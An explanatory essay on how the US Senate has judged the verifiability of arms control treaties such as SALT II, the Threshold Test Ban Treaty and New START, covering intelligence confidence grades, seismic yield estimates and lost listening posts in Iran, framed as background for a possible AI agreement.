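# United States Senate disputes over arms control verification, and what they suggest about an AI agreement

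## What does the Senate decide when it judges whether a treaty can be verified?

Under the US Constitution, a president can sign a treaty but cannot ratify it, and so bind the country, until two-thirds of the senators voting have consented. In an arms control treaty, rival states agree to limit, give up or stop testing weapons. Since the 1970s, much of the Senate's argument over such treaties has been about verification, meaning whether the United States would find out if the other side cheated, and whether it would find out soon enough to respond. Senators argued about this when they debated SALT II, a 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear forces; the 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished Soviet and American intermediate-range ground-launched missiles; the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999; and New START, which it approved in 2010. The same question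 would come up if a president asked the Senate to approve an agreement with China on artificial intelligence.

When senators judge whether a treaty can be verified, each has to decide how much undetected cheating to accept in exchange for the treaty's benefits. Verifiability is therefore not quite a technical property that an engineer could measure. Senators take no separate vote on it, but vote on the treaty as a whole.

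### The vote and the conditions

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. A president whose party holds 55 seats and stays united then needs 12 votes from the other party. Absences reduce the number required. Only 97 senators voted on New START, so 65 votes would have been enough, and it passed by 71 to 26. Ericson (1988), in *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, a guide for the conservative Heritage Foundation, pointed out that this arithmetic makes the filibuster nearly useless against treaties. Sustaining a filibuster takes 41 senators, seven more than are needed to defeat a treaty outright.

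Changes to the text and conditions on consent need only a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a procedural guide by Congress's own research staff. So 51 senators can attach a demand, and 34 can then refuse the result. (Presidents can also make executive agreements, which escape the two-thirds rule.)

A treaty goes first to the Foreign Relations Committee, which takes testimony and reports a resolution of ratification, the text on which the full Senate votes. The committee can also hold a treaty for years, because treaties, unlike bills, do not lapse when a Congress ends. The Armed Services and Intelligence Committees have no formal power over the treaty, but both usually review it. The Intelligence Committee is especially influential on verification because its members see the classified evidence. It reported on SALT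 II before the Foreign Relations Committee had finished its work. Carter, in *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, welcomed that report as grounds for "full confidence" on verification and looked forward to the testimony that the Intelligence Committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, and Senator Barry Goldwater were about to give to Foreign Relations.

Senators who dislike part of a treaty have several ways to respond, which differ mainly in what they require of the other country. An amendment changes the treaty's text, so the president cannot ratify the treaty until the other party agrees to the change, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) explains. A reservation changes what the United States is bound to do without changing the text, and the other party may object. An understanding states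 how the Senate reads a term. Ericson's example came from the INF Treaty, which let either side cancel an inspection because of "force majeure", meaning events beyond its control. The Senate could have recorded whether it took that to cover only bad weather or broken machinery too. A declaration gives the Senate's opinion on a related matter and requires nothing of the other party. Senators can also attach conditions that bind only the president, such as a duty to certify something or report to Congress, as they did with New START.

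The boundaries between these categories have caused trouble. During the SALT II hearings, Foreign Relations staff advised that if Moscow received a reservation, its silence would count as consent. A group of Yale professors, including Eugene Rostow and Robert Bork, replied that international law did not guarantee this. The committee agreed with the professors. It dropped the old labels and sorted its conditions into three groups: those it would not formally send to Moscow, those it would send but that did not need Soviet acceptance, and those that required explicit Soviet agreement before the treaty took effect. The Senate never voted on SALT II, and the committee later went back to the old names.

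### How one country watches another

Monitoring means collecting and analysing information about what the other side is doing. Most of this information comes from what treaties call national technical means, which are a country's own satellites, radars, seismometers and listening posts that work without the other side's help. Negotiators deliberately left the term undefined. *Technology and politics*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that a vague term let both sides avoid a long haggle over limits and left room for new sensors, but could lead to later disputes over methods that one side did not recognise. In the SALT agreements of 1972, the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's technical means and not to hide weapons from them.

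These systems were already very good by the end of that decade. Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper two Ohio State University scholars wrote for a mock Senate hearing, put the resolution of the newest American satellites at roughly six inches to a foot from 100 miles up. That is more than enough to count missile silos or submarines under construction, but photographs cannot show what is under a roof or beneath cloud.

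Telemetry fills part of the gap. A missile on a test flight radios data back to its own engineers, and a foreign listening post can pick up the same signal. From it, analysts can work out the missile's launch weight, the weight it can throw at a target, how long its engines burned, and how many times it manoeuvred to release a re-entry vehicle, the part that would carry a warhead in war. Analysts lose all this if the testing country encrypts the signal. SALT II banned encryption that would impede verification but did not specify which data verification needed, so the testing country decided for itself. The 1991 START Treaty was stricter. It banned encryption on almost all flights and required the two sides to exchange tapes of the data.

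From SALT II onwards the parties also exchanged data on their own forces, at first a short list of totals and later a detailed inventory with locations. On-site inspection, first carried out on a large scale in the Soviet Union and the United States under the INF Treaty, serves mainly to check those declarations. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* stresses that START inspections confirmed what satellites and declarations had already supplied, rather than providing an independent source of information. Checking declarations could still expose violations. Under START each side listed the serial numbers of its mobile missiles, so if an inspector arrived at short notice and found an unlisted missile, it was evidence of a violation whatever its purpose. Because satellites could not watch a missile factory constantly or tell which vehicles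 leaving it carried missiles, START also provided for permanent inspectors outside the gates of the plants that assembled mobile missiles.

Verification is the judgment, based partly on monitoring, of whether the other side is complying. The Congressional Research Service calls it "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because the evidence will nearly always contain gaps and the treaty's own wording may be unclear. Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia had plenty of monitoring but no means of verifying compliance. When they agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to no more than 2,200 each, START's inspectors were still at work and each side had a great deal of information about the other. But the new treaty contained no agreed definition of the warheads it limited, so each side announced its own count and neither could check the other's.

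### "Adequate" and "effective"

No treaty is perfectly verifiable, so officials have needed a term for "good enough". President Nixon used "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT negotiators. In 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The House had wanted "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it considered the word less ambiguous. According to SIPRI's 1985 study *The politics of verification*, the standard under Nixon, Ford and Carter was that American intelligence would detect "any Soviet cheating which would pose a significant military risk", or which would affect the strategic balance, "in time for the United States to respond effectively".

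Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, supplied the argument for accepting "adequate" verification. He said that any cheating large enough to matter militarily would be too large to hide, and that anything smaller would hardly be worth the political risk. One senator objected to the word, asking how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband told her he was "adequately faithful". Brown answered that, in that case as in this, it would depend on the alternative. His answer had some merit, because an arms agency publication of the period listed a treaty's political benefits among the things that determine how much verification it needs.

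The Reagan administration brought back the term "effective". Its officials argued that the Soviet Union might break treaty provisions even where it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it ignored this. Rostow, by then head of the arms control agency, wanted provisions that would give timely warning of real threats and make ambiguous situations less likely. Yet when Paul Nitze, a senior Reagan adviser, defined effective verification for the Senate's INF hearings in 1988, he asked only that the United States detect a move beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way" in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition at the START hearings in 1992 and added a requirement that the system also detect "patterns of marginal violations", even where these posed no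 immediate danger to the United States. Hafemeister, who worked on those hearings as a Foreign Relations Committee aide, quotes this addition in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

SIPRI called the new word "little more than a semantic and symbolic device" for breaking with earlier presidents, and the Congressional Research Service found the two standards much alike in testimony. This view seems right about Nitze's definition, which Carter's officials could have used unchanged, but less obviously right about Baker's.

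Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 missiles. American planners judge that fewer than 100 extra missiles would make no difference in a war, and the other side would need three years to build and field 100 in secret. The monitoring system has a 95 per cent chance of detecting that programme within its first year, and the United States would then need eighteen months to offset it. In nearly every case, the United States could finish responding within two and a half years of the programme's start, before all 100 missiles were fielded, so the treaty is adequately verifiable.

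Suppose instead that the other side hides only five missiles a year, and that the same satellites and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of noticing each year. After five years it has 25 illegal missiles. If each year's chance is independent of the others, there is still about a one-in-three probability (0.8 multiplied by itself five times) that nobody in Washington knows. This does not matter by the standard of the 1970s. It is a failure on a strict reading of Baker's standard, because the system too often misses a pattern of marginal violations. But the treaty passes again under Nitze's definition of "effective" verification.

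### Chance, time and harm

The treaty in the example could also fail the more lenient standard with the same sensors. If American factories needed three years instead of eighteen months to offset the extra missiles, the warning would come too late. If the treaty allowed 20 missiles rather than 1,000, five hidden ones might matter a lot. Both standards depend on the chance of detection, the time left to respond and the harm the violation would do, so a figure for any one of these means little without the other two.

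Intelligence agencies tell senators how likely they are to detect a violation, usually as a graded level of confidence. Outsiders have tried to calculate this likelihood. Scholars at the Mershon Center divided a new weapons programme into research, development, testing, production and deployment. They set research aside as the hardest stage to see, and supposed that the Soviet Union had an even chance of hiding each of the other four. The chance of hiding all four would then be one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the four chances as independent, and a state that can conceal a factory may also be good at concealing tests. It also counts discovery at deployment as a success, even though that stage leaves the least time to respond.

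It is also not obvious how high the chance of detecting a violation should be. SIPRI contrasts a government that wants assurance, and so asks for about 90 per cent, with one that thinks a 30 per cent chance would deter cheating. The answer depends a lot on how strongly a government suspects that the other side wants to cheat. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification measures because neither country had any interest in evading it.

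Detection takes time for analysis as well as for a satellite to pass overhead. Gordon Humphrey, a Republican senator opposed to SALT II, complained in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980) that the Soviet Union had reportedly first flown its SS-19 missile in early 1973 and that American analysts took until early 1975 to be sure enough of its size to raise the matter. He also argued that detection was worthless if the United States lacked the strength or the will to respond, and he believed that it increasingly lacked both. Many analysts of the period agreed with him. Better monitoring cannot meet this objection, so a senator who holds it has a reason to reject almost any treaty with that adversary.

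The Senate's term for cheating that does serious harm is a "militarily significant violation", meaning one large enough to change the balance of forces or the security of the United States. Planners worried most about breakout, a rapid move beyond the limits using weapons prepared in secret or kept in reserve. SIPRI treats risk as the probability that a violation succeeds multiplied by its consequences, so a breakout can be a serious risk even when it is unlikely. A treaty can reduce the consequences directly. START allowed each side no more than 250 spare missiles for its mobile launchers, which limited the size of a breakout without ruling one out.

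Which violations count as significant depends on what one thinks nuclear weapons are for. Someone who believes that a secure ability to retaliate is enough can tolerate quite large violations, while someone who believes that a lead in numbers brings political leverage will want a monitoring system that catches small ones. SIPRI describes a proposal to end the production of material for nuclear weapons that would treat verification as adequate if it had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That is one per cent a year, or enough material for at least 1,000 weapons annually. Brown, who had defended adequate verification as defense secretary, thought that a president who accepted such a figure would "quite likely make the front page of the New York Times".

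## How do intelligence agencies tell the Senate how likely they are to catch cheating?

Senators learn the odds of catching cheating from several documents, most of them secret. The intelligence agencies estimate how likely they are to detect particular violations, the administration reports on whether the treaty can be verified, and the Senate Intelligence Committee reviews the evidence and advises the rest of the Senate. One of the fullest public accounts dates from 1990, when the Senate took up the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty in 1974, agreeing not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1990 American officials had spent most of a decade saying that the Soviet Union was probably breaking the limit, largely because of how they had calculated the size of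 its tests.

### From the sensor to the senator

Intelligence agencies first collect data from satellites, seismometers and, where a treaty allows them, inspectors. Analysts then sort the data and check one source against another. The Congressional Research Service points out that more data can complicate the analysis if it is unreliable or conflicts with what analysts already have.

The agencies next have to agree on a formal judgment. For the test ban, this took nearly two years, according to the account that Boren (1990), who chaired the Intelligence Committee, gave the Senate. The committee asked the Director of Central Intelligence in September 1988 how well the United States could monitor the treaty. A panel of atomic energy specialists from several agencies produced a first analysis in July 1989, and the agencies issued their joint formal judgment, called a National Intelligence Estimate,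 in July 1990. The agencies do not always agree. In 1988, they differed over how many missiles the Soviet Union had of a type that the INF Treaty would abolish.

In a monitoring estimate, analysts state how confident they are that they would detect a violation of each limit or ban in the treaty. High confidence means they would very probably detect it, moderate confidence means they might well detect it but could also miss it, and low confidence means they would probably miss it. These bands are broad, and two senators may attach quite different percentages to "moderate". Confidence can also vary a lot within one treaty. In 1990 the committee found American capabilities sufficient to monitor the 150-kiloton limit. It expected more difficulty with two lower thresholds, 35 and 50 kilotons, above which new rules would let each side inspect or measure the other's tests on site.

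Since 1977, arms control law has required the administration to report separately to Congress on how far the parts of an agreement can be verified. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency originally had this duty. It now belongs to the secretary of state, who must assume that the other country could use any means of concealment that the treaty does not expressly forbid. The administration usually wants the treaty approved. Its report also covers verification, which is broader than monitoring, so it can judge a provision favourably even if the agencies expressed low confidence about it, for instance because a violation would gain the other side very little.

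The Intelligence Committee can question both groups of officials. For the test ban, it held three hearings, sent staff to places involved in American testing and monitoring, and unanimously approved a 116-page classified report. Any senator could read the report in the committee's offices. The committee also published a short list of findings, as it had published conclusions on SALT II in 1979. The full Senate can also discuss secret evidence in closed session. Senators received the agencies' 2010 estimate on New START in classified form.

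### What a grade leaves out

A grade gives only the chance of detecting a violation, not the harm an undetected one would do. Analysts may have high confidence that they would notice a new submarine and low confidence that they would notice ten spare missiles in a warehouse, but senators still have to decide whether ten missiles matter.

Boren's committee tried to close this gap before the agencies wrote their estimate. It asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff what level of Soviet evasion he would consider militarily significant, and the secretary of energy what equipment, effort and testing programme that evasion would require. The agencies could then estimate their chance of catching militarily significant cheating, instead of cheating in general.

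Confidence also depends on how hard analysts assume the other side will try to hide. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's technical advisers, found that seismic networks could detect and identify explosions below one kiloton if nobody tried to disguise them. If a state did try to hide its tests, for example by exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity to muffle it, experts agreed only that tests above 10 kilotons could be monitored well. Both figures are correct, but a senator who hears either one without its assumption will get the wrong impression.

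A grade also doesn't cover how likely the other side is to cheat. In 1990, none of the executive branch witnesses who testified to the committee expected the Soviet Union to try.

### With the treaty or without it

Suppose a treaty bans a type of mobile missile and provides for inspections. The agencies think they have a 40 per cent chance of finding a secret missile within a year with inspections, and a 20 per cent chance with satellites alone. If a senator asks whether the agencies can monitor the treaty, the answer is not very well, because they would probably miss the missile. If the senator asks whether they would know more with the treaty than without it, the answer is clearly yes, because the treaty doubles their chance of finding the missile.

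The agencies use the same evidence to answer both questions, but they compare it with different things. For the first question, they compare what they can see with what the treaty forbids. An ambitious treaty does worse than a modest one because it forbids more things that are hard to see. For the second, they compare what they can see under the treaty with what they would see without it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States would fly its satellites over Russia with or without a treaty, but can send inspectors only if a treaty provides for them. Jon Kyl, a Republican senator, used the second comparison in November 2009, when he warned that the United States would lose "a significant source of information" about Russian nuclear forces when START expired.

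Supporters of a treaty prefer the second question, but even a favorable answer does not show that the Senate should approve the treaty, because the treaty also limits American forces. A senator can reasonably think that better information does not justify those limits. Opponents who ask only the first question overlook that rejecting the treaty does not make the hidden missile any easier to find.

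Both questions arose over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), two critics of the Reagan administration's testing policy, recount that the original treaty required each side to hand over data on its tests once both had ratified, including the yields of two explosions from each geologically distinct testing area. Several senators held back from ratifying because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Without ratification, the United States did not receive the data that would have improved its measurements. The two countries exchanged the data in June 1988, fourteen years after the signing. However, the original treaty gave the United States no means of checking the yields that Moscow supplied, and many experts questioned the value of unchecked figures.

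### How a seismic wave becomes a yield

Secretary of State Kissinger raised the proposed limit to 150 kilotons because Defense Secretary Schlesinger insisted on it, not because of what seismometers could measure. The director of the arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon had proposed 100 in Moscow. All three levels were well within the range that stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor, but it was difficult to tell whether a particular test had yielded 140 kilotons or 200.

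Seismologists worked this out in two steps. First they measured the fastest waves from the explosion, called P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth, and calculated a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the time in seconds that one cycle of the wave takes, and C corrects for distance. They averaged this over many stations. Then they converted magnitude into yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

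m = a + b log Y + bias correction

Y is the yield in kilotons, a and b are constants, and the last term allows for differences in the rock under different test sites. The logarithms are to base 10. The government kept its own constants secret, but scientists published theirs. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave this formula for large explosions in Nevada:

log Y = 1.25m − 4.95

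For the main Soviet site, at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, obtained:

m = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y

The largest Soviet tests of the late 1970s and 1980s had a magnitude of about 6.2. Under the Nevada formula, log Y is 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95, or 2.80, which gives a yield of about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit. Under the Kazakh formula, log Y is (6.2 − 4.48) ÷ 0.79, or 2.18, which gives 150 kilotons.

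The difference comes from the rock. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten, rock deep beneath it absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock under Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid and absorbs less, so a bomb of the same size produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan. American scientists had seen this effect on their own territory in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device, Long Shot, on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

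One remedy was to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude before applying the Nevada formula. Each tenth of a magnitude unit in the correction changes the estimated yield by about a quarter to a third.

| How analysts treat a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | about 630 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, correction of 0.2 | about 355 kilotons |
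| Nevada formula, correction of 0.45 | about 175 kilotons |
| Kazakh formula | about 150 kilotons |

### The charge of cheating

Both countries began to observe the limit in 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. The US Air Force, which ran the monitoring network, soon reported Soviet tests well above the limit. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the estimates needed a correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, however, it chose a figure about half as large as the seismic data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh put the official correction at 0.2, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40.

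Opponents of a test ban saw the same change as political. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* says that the Carter White House ordered the intelligence agencies to adopt a method that cut their estimates in half, and that within a year the Soviet Union nearly doubled the size of its tests. Both claims have some basis. A correction of 0.2 lowers the Nevada estimate by 44 per cent, and the magnitude of the largest Kazakh tests did rise after 1976, from about 5.8 to 6.2. On the Kazakh formula, however, that is a rise from 47 kilotons to 150, so the tests grew to the limit and then stopped growing. The Soviet Union may also have moved its bigger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site. Whatever the White House wanted in 1977, the correction was in the right direction but too small.

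In 1987 President Reagan nevertheless used the estimates to make a formal accusation, reporting to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty's obligations. The CIA revised its method during the 1980s, and by 1988 the official correction had risen several times as evidence for a larger one accumulated. Each increase lowered the estimated size of past Soviet tests, but the administration did not withdraw the accusation. In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency told a House committee that the evidence for it had grown stronger. When members asked him to explain, he replied that the United States considered a violation likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. That reasoning is poor, because being unable to verify compliance does not make a violation likely.

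Even if the Soviet Union was complying, a few of its tests would probably have measured above the limit. Every method of measurement has some random error, so about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear larger. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had a central estimate above the limit, and that about as many American tests did when measured the same way. A bomb may also explode with more force than its designers intended. The treaty's negotiators foresaw this and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

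### What "a factor of two" meant

Officials usually described the accuracy of seismic estimates as "a factor of two". This means that if a test yields 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half will fall between 118 and 190. In 1974 the Nixon administration considered this accuracy good enough.

In 1987 a Defense Department witness, Robert Barker, made the figure sound much worse when he told two Senate committees that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have, "with 95 percent probability", an actual yield as high as 300. This could easily mislead a senator into thinking that the Soviet Union was almost certain to get away with a test of twice the legal size. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that the chance of a 300-kiloton test registering as 150 or less was below one in 40. The chance that two such tests would both register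 that low was about one in 1,600, and for all three of three tests it was about one in 64,000. The error might equally make the first illegal test look like 450 kilotons.

But multiplying the odds in this way is valid only for random errors, which change from test to test. According to the same study, most of the uncertainty at the Soviet site was systematic, because nobody outside the Soviet Union had calibrated it with explosions of known yield. If the Americans had underestimated the yield of every Soviet test, three illegal tests could have gone undetected almost as easily as one. To exploit this, though, Moscow would have had to know that the American estimates were too low, and the Air Force panel had deliberately chosen a correction that made them too high.

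Barker had a better argument about military significance. He said many Soviet warheads by then had yields of around 500 kilotons, so a secret test at 300 to 450 kilotons could be militarily useful in a way it had not been in 1974. This was a reason to want better measurements, though it did not show that any such test had taken place.

### The joint experiment and the 1990 vote

Reagan proposed measuring yields more accurately with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3, and then adopted that figure as its standard for adequate verification. The New York Times reported that government experts were divided over the proposal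 when the treaty returned to Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismometers could be just as accurate once the Soviet site had been calibrated, which could be done with CORRTEX. After that, foreign technicians would not need to attend every test.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one explosion at its test site, having agreed that both explosions would yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The governments kept the official results secret, but figures reached the press. For the Soviet test of 14 September, Sykes cites reported on-site readings of 115 kilotons by the Americans and 122 by the Soviets. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from distant seismic stations, using formulas derived before the test. This was strong evidence that seismologists'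 yield estimates for the Kazakh site were about right.

CORRTEX measured the American test at between 155 and 163 kilotons, an apparent violation of the limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured the planned 140. American officials said that the test had been below the limit and that neither side was concerned. They were probably right, since a reading of 163 for a yield of 140 is well within a factor of 1.3. Soviet tests with readings slightly over the limit deserved the same allowance for error.

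In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. On 1 June, Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols for this treaty and its companion on peaceful nuclear explosions. The protocols allowed inspectors, CORRTEX measurements and seismic stations inside the testing country.

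That September, the Intelligence Committee found that the Soviet Union could test slightly above the 150-kiloton limit without the United States being certain of it, but could not exceed the limit by much without "a lengthy, costly and risky covert evasion effort". For example, Soviet engineers might make a 300-kiloton test look like about 35 kilotons by exploding it in a large cavity, but the cavity would take years and hundreds of millions of dollars to dig, and might still be discovered. The committee ruled out any major past violation. It thought the Soviet record was consistent either with full compliance or with a few slight breaches of doubtful military use, and said this uncertainty had been reason enough to negotiate stricter rules.

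The committee worried more that Soviet inspectors would spy in Nevada. It found that the government had not fully assessed this risk, and it recommended that the president delay ratification until he could certify that there was enough money and time for security measures. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, promised in a letter that the administration would do nothing under the treaty to compromise vulnerable programmes. Boren was personally satisfied with the promise, partly because the United States might miss the chance to monitor a Soviet test if it delayed ratification.

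On 25 September 1990 the Senate consented to the treaty by 98 votes to 0. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, before the treaty entered into force in December, so American inspectors never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

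## Why did verification become the central dispute over SALT II?

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. A few months earlier, the revolution in Iran had deprived the United States of two listening posts that tracked Soviet missile tests. The treaty provided for no inspections, so senators had to decide whether the remaining satellites, radars and listening posts were good enough to verify compliance. Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) quoted Joseph Biden, a Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, as saying in July that verification would be "the cutting issue" in the committee and ultimately on the Senate floor. That fairly described the debate in the spring and early summer, but by December the argument had moved towards Soviet military strength and American defence spending.

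### What American sensors could check

SALT II allowed each side a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981. It also set three lower limits within that total, according to a treaty history from the Federation of American Scientists. Each side could have a combined 1,320 bombers with long-range cruise missiles and launchers for missiles with MIRVs, which are warheads that separate and fly to different targets. No more than 1,200 of these could be launchers for MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 of those launchers could be for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each side could introduce one new type of ICBM before the treaty expired at the end of 1985.

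Launchers were the easiest thing to count because missile silos are large and take a long time to dig, and the Soviet Union built its missile submarines in the open at a few known yards. The Mershon Center scholars, who favoured the treaty, conceded that Moscow might manage to hide 100 extra ICBMs of an existing type. That is about 4 per cent of the treaty's limit of 2,250 launchers.

*The Battle Over Verification* (Bennett and Kupperman, 1979) was a newspaper debate about verifying SALT II. Paul Bennett, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said launcher counts were so reliable that critics usually did not mention them. Charles Kupperman, of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group opposed to the treaty, correctly replied that SALT II did not limit how many missiles the Soviet Union could make and store, and that satellites could not see inside a shed. The negotiators had limited launchers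 partly because they could count them. They also banned equipment for reloading silos quickly. This ban was easier to check than the size of a stockpile because crews would need heavy machinery and spare missiles close to the silos.

Multiple warheads were harder to verify, since a photograph of a silo does not show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so the negotiators wrote a counting rule. Once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, and so did every launcher of a type that had held or fired one. The treaty also froze the warheads on each type of missile at the highest number tested, which was ten for the Soviet SS-18, six for the SS-19 and four for the SS-17. In several tests, the SS-18 had performed the manoeuvres for releasing extra warheads without releasing them. The treaty counted each such manoeuvre as a warhead.

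American analysts therefore had to watch a few test ranges instead of looking inside more than a thousand silos. Soviet test warheads came down within range of a powerful American radar on Shemya, an island in the Aleutians. The rule would fail if the Soviet Union deployed more warheads on a missile than it had ever tested. The Mershon Center thought this unlikely, because a different load changes how a missile flies and small errors grow over intercontinental distances.

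New missile types caused the most trouble. Without a definition of "new", either side could have replaced its whole force and called each missile a modification. Burt (1979), in *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues*, reported in April that Moscow had accepted an American proposal to count a missile as new if its main specifications, such as size and weight, rose or fell by more than 5 per cent. The treaty text, which FAS reproduces, made an exception for a missile that was lighter because it carried fewer warheads or decoys. Analysts would therefore sometimes need to know why a missile was lighter, as well as by how much.

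Suppose an existing missile weighs 100 tonnes at launch and its successor weighs 107. The successor is a new type because its launch weight differs by more than 5 per cent. But if analysts can measure launch weight only to within 10 tonnes, they can't distinguish it from a permitted modification weighing 104 tonnes. A limit this narrow is useful only with very good measurements.

Nobody claimed to be able to verify a cruise missile's range. A three-year protocol banned the deployment of land- and sea-based cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometres, but an air force can trust such a missile without testing it at full range. Satellites also could not distinguish a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one. Bennett and the Mershon Center answered that the Soviet Union was too far behind in this technology to break the limit before it expired. The Mershon Center estimated the gap at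 about ten years. Kupperman listed longer-range Soviet cruise missiles on submarines among the threats that the United States could not verify. If Bennett was right about Soviet technology, an unverifiable limit posed little risk to the United States for three years, but it would have been a poor model for a permanent treaty.

The Soviet Backfire bomber posed a different kind of problem because the United States could count the planes and watch the factory but could not easily tell how far they could fly. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), an Air Force colonel's study written at the State Department, describes early estimates that gave the plane a range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, enough to reach the United States, though perhaps not to return without refuelling. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed about the plane's performance,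 and the chief American negotiator concluded that his side had a weak case for counting it as a heavy bomber.

SALT II's ceilings did not cover the Backfire bomber, but Moscow gave a separate assurance about it that included a limit on production. The Mershon Center acknowledged that Soviet engineers could probably extend the plane's range without being detected. The limit on production, which was easier to monitor, was meant to make up for this. Croker did not consider Backfire a major issue in SALT II, but found it was among the most popular issues with the treaty's opponents.

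The negotiators banned the Soviet Union's intercontinental SS-16 missile outright because they could not have monitored a limit on it. The SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Europe and Asia, consisted of the SS-16's first two stages and used an identical launcher. If the Soviet Union had deployed both, American analysts would have struggled to tell them apart.

### The posts in Iran

The CIA had run one post since 1958, in the grounds of a palace of the Shah's at Behshahr, near the Caspian Sea. It had run the other since 1964, at 6,500 feet in the mountains near Kabkan, where 15 to 18 Americans worked at a time. Kabkan was about 650 miles from Tyuratam, the main Soviet missile test range, in Kazakhstan. The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*, which draws on a declassified official history, explains that this was much closer than any other American station. American technicians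 abandoned Behshahr on 31 January 1979. Revolutionaries held the staff at Kabkan captive before they got out in late February, according to press reports collected in FAS's *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases* (2024).

The United States used these sites to pick up telemetry and track missiles by radar soon after launch, while their engines were burning. The data gave analysts the engine power and launch weight they needed for the rule on new types. Losing the sites did not affect the count of silos and submarines, which came from satellites. It had little effect on the count of warheads, which the Shemya radar observed at the end of their flight.

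Bennett thought the remaining sensors could cover most of the gap. Satellites still photographed test missiles on the ground, which showed their dimensions, and analysts could calculate payload weight from the Aleutian radar. He accepted that the American stations in Turkey were older and farther away and missed some valuable data. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the Caucasus mountains blocked signals from the crucial early part of the flight. Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* (1979) reported his charge that it was "fraudulent" to say stations in Turkey could do the same job. It also reported a second loss, in which a former CIA clerk sold the Soviet Union, for $3,000, the technical manual for the newest American photographic satellite, the KH-11.

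In April, secret testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee by Admiral Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, was leaked to the press. Turner had reportedly said that the United States could not fully make up for the loss of the Iranian posts until 1984. Jake Garn, a Utah Republican on the committee, said that verifying the treaty was now impossible. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, replied on 17 April in a statement that appeared in The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979). He agreed that full recovery would take until 1983 or 1984, but estimated that in about a year the United States could regain enough capability to verify SALT II adequately.

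The two estimates seemed to conflict because they concerned different things. Turner was estimating when the United States would again collect everything the posts had supplied. A CIA spokesman backed Brown's distinction and told Burt that much of what the posts collected had no bearing on the treaty. Brown was also not worried about the intervening year, because the Soviet Union would need about 20 test flights over several years to develop a new missile. The United States could miss several flights and still measure the missile on the others.

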